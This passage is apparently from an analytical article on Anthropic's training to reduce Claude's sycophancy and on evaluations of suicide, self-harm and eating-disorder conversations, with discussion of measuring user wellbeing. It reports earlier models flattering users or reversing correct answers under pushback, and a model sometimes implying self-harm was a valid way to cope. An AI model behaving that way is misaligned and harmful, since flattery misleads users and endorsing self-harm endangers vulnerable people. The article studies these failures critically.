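Pushback can't explain most of the 16-point gap between relationship conversations and the average, unless it has a far stronger effect in arguments about partners than elsewhere. One-sided stories, which Anthropic also mentions, are a good candidate. Claude never hears the partner's side, whereas a user who asks about a mortgage can paste in the terms.

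### Training Claude on invented conversations

Anthropic identified what users did that led Claude to give sycophantic replies, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic then generated conversations that followed these patterns. One might resemble the case of the man who missed his girlfriend's birthday dinner. Claude suggests that he apologise, and he responds with five stories about times she overreacted.

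For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies. A separate copy of Claude then graded each reply on how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave. This is similar to the option in Anderson and colleagues' proposal that needed the fewest resources, which was to score single replies for habits associated with wellbeing. Users' approval played no part in the grading.

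The grader could still have the habits the training is meant to correct. Claude wrote the replies, graded them and later judged whether the new model was less sycophantic. If Claude tends to overlook a subtle kind of flattery, the training would not remove it and the test would not detect it. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grader's judgments by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

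To test the result, the company used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so prefilling makes it harder for them to change course. After telling the man twice that his girlfriend was being unreasonable, Claude would have to contradict itself to give him better advice.

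In this stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. It was also less sycophantic across personal guidance as a whole, as was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic trained with the same kind of data. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

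The rate halved on a test that used only conversations older models had got wrong, from people who had chosen to send feedback. Selecting such cases gives a newer model an advantage, as in OpenAI's automated test. The result therefore does not mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%.

Anthropic also cautions that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data. Many other things changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company did not train the same model without the invented conversations. In its summary, it attributes the gains on other subjects to generalisation from the relationship training. But a model that had become better at following its constitution for any other reason would show the same pattern. Training a smaller model twice, with and without the invented conversations, would help separate these explanations and cost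 less than repeating the full training.

### Recent Claude models over whole conversations

Later system cards for Claude include tests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On single messages about suicide and self-harm that pose a clear risk, the models now score so high that their results barely differ. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately 97.2% of the time and the three newer models 98.6–99.3% of the time.

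Tests of whole conversations are more revealing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, describes a test in which another model plays a user, following a description written by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation passes only if Claude behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the test without a system prompt, as a software developer might use Claude, and with the system prompt from its website, claude.ai.

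| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |

The whole-conversation scores are imprecise. Fable 5.1's score of 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, about what a sample of 50 conversations would give, so the differences between models tested without a system prompt may be due to chance.

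Part of the drop from 99% to 60% comes from the way of counting. If a chatbot gave an appropriate reply 95% of the time, and failures were independent, the share of ten-reply conversations without a failure would be:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

The same chatbot would score 95% on OpenAI's measure for simulated conversations, which counts individual replies. A reader who compared the two companies' scores could easily conclude that one model was far safer, even though both behaved identically.

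The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%. As in HumaneBench, the model could already give better replies, but post-training had not made it do so reliably. People who use Claude through another company's app depend on that company to write a good system prompt.

Anthropic's experts found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, or endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. Before launch, the company added instructions to the claude.ai prompt against describing self-harm as effective, which partly corrected these faults.

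In conversations about eating disorders, the model was less likely to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Anthropic counts this as an improvement because it may encourage people to seek other support. But OpenAI's example of a good reply to the user who preferred AI to people includes an offer of this kind. Two developers can each succeed in training a model to give the replies they consider good, yet disagree about which replies serve the user.

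The newest card, for Fable and Mythos 5.2, dates from November 2026. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's safeguards scores had slipped somewhat overall but that most were still very high, and suspected that the grading criteria were sometimes at fault.

### Have users benefited?

All of these measures describe the models' replies. Neither company appears to have published a study showing that its wellbeing training left users less lonely, less distressed or more satisfied with their lives. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, how people acted afterwards or whom they would otherwise have asked. About 22% of people in its sample mentioned having sought support elsewhere. The company suggests follow-up interviews with users.

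Earlier trials give some indirect reasons for optimism. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial suggests that reducing sycophancy could leave people more satisfied with their social lives. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to discourage attachment might make some people less dependent on it but no less lonely.

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues took place months after OpenAI's update, but it does not show whether the training worked because it did not compare ChatGPT before and after the update. Its participants also used AI mostly for practical tasks, whereas OpenAI had changed how the model handles rare and sensitive conversations. The trial of the Flourish app by Cachia and colleagues, published in January 2026, measured users' wellbeing, but it tested a separate product built on older models.

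Developers can track their users' wellbeing over time. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked 299 American adults who used a model trained for mental health and who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and loneliness had also decreased.

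The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this improvement the model caused. The workbook group in the Limbic trial improved too. Results also varied widely around the average, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding. Still, the study measured what happened to people, which can't be done by scoring a model's replies.

OpenAI could run a much stronger test because it already compares versions of ChatGPT in experiments with real users. It could give a random half of those users an update a few weeks early, then ask both halves how lonely they felt and how often they had seen friends.

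To detect a benefit to the few users who are over-attached, the company would have to analyse their answers separately. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, an experiment with 1 million people would include about 1,500 of them. If 800 of these answered the survey, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need to identify over-attached users from messages they sent before the experiment, because a new model might change what people write as well as how they feel.

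Withholding a better response from suicidal users for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend. An experiment on emotional reliance would be easier to defend, because people disagree about which replies help. If ChatGPT tells the widow that it can't replace a friend, she might ring one, or she might feel rebuffed and switch to a companion app that tells her it loves her.
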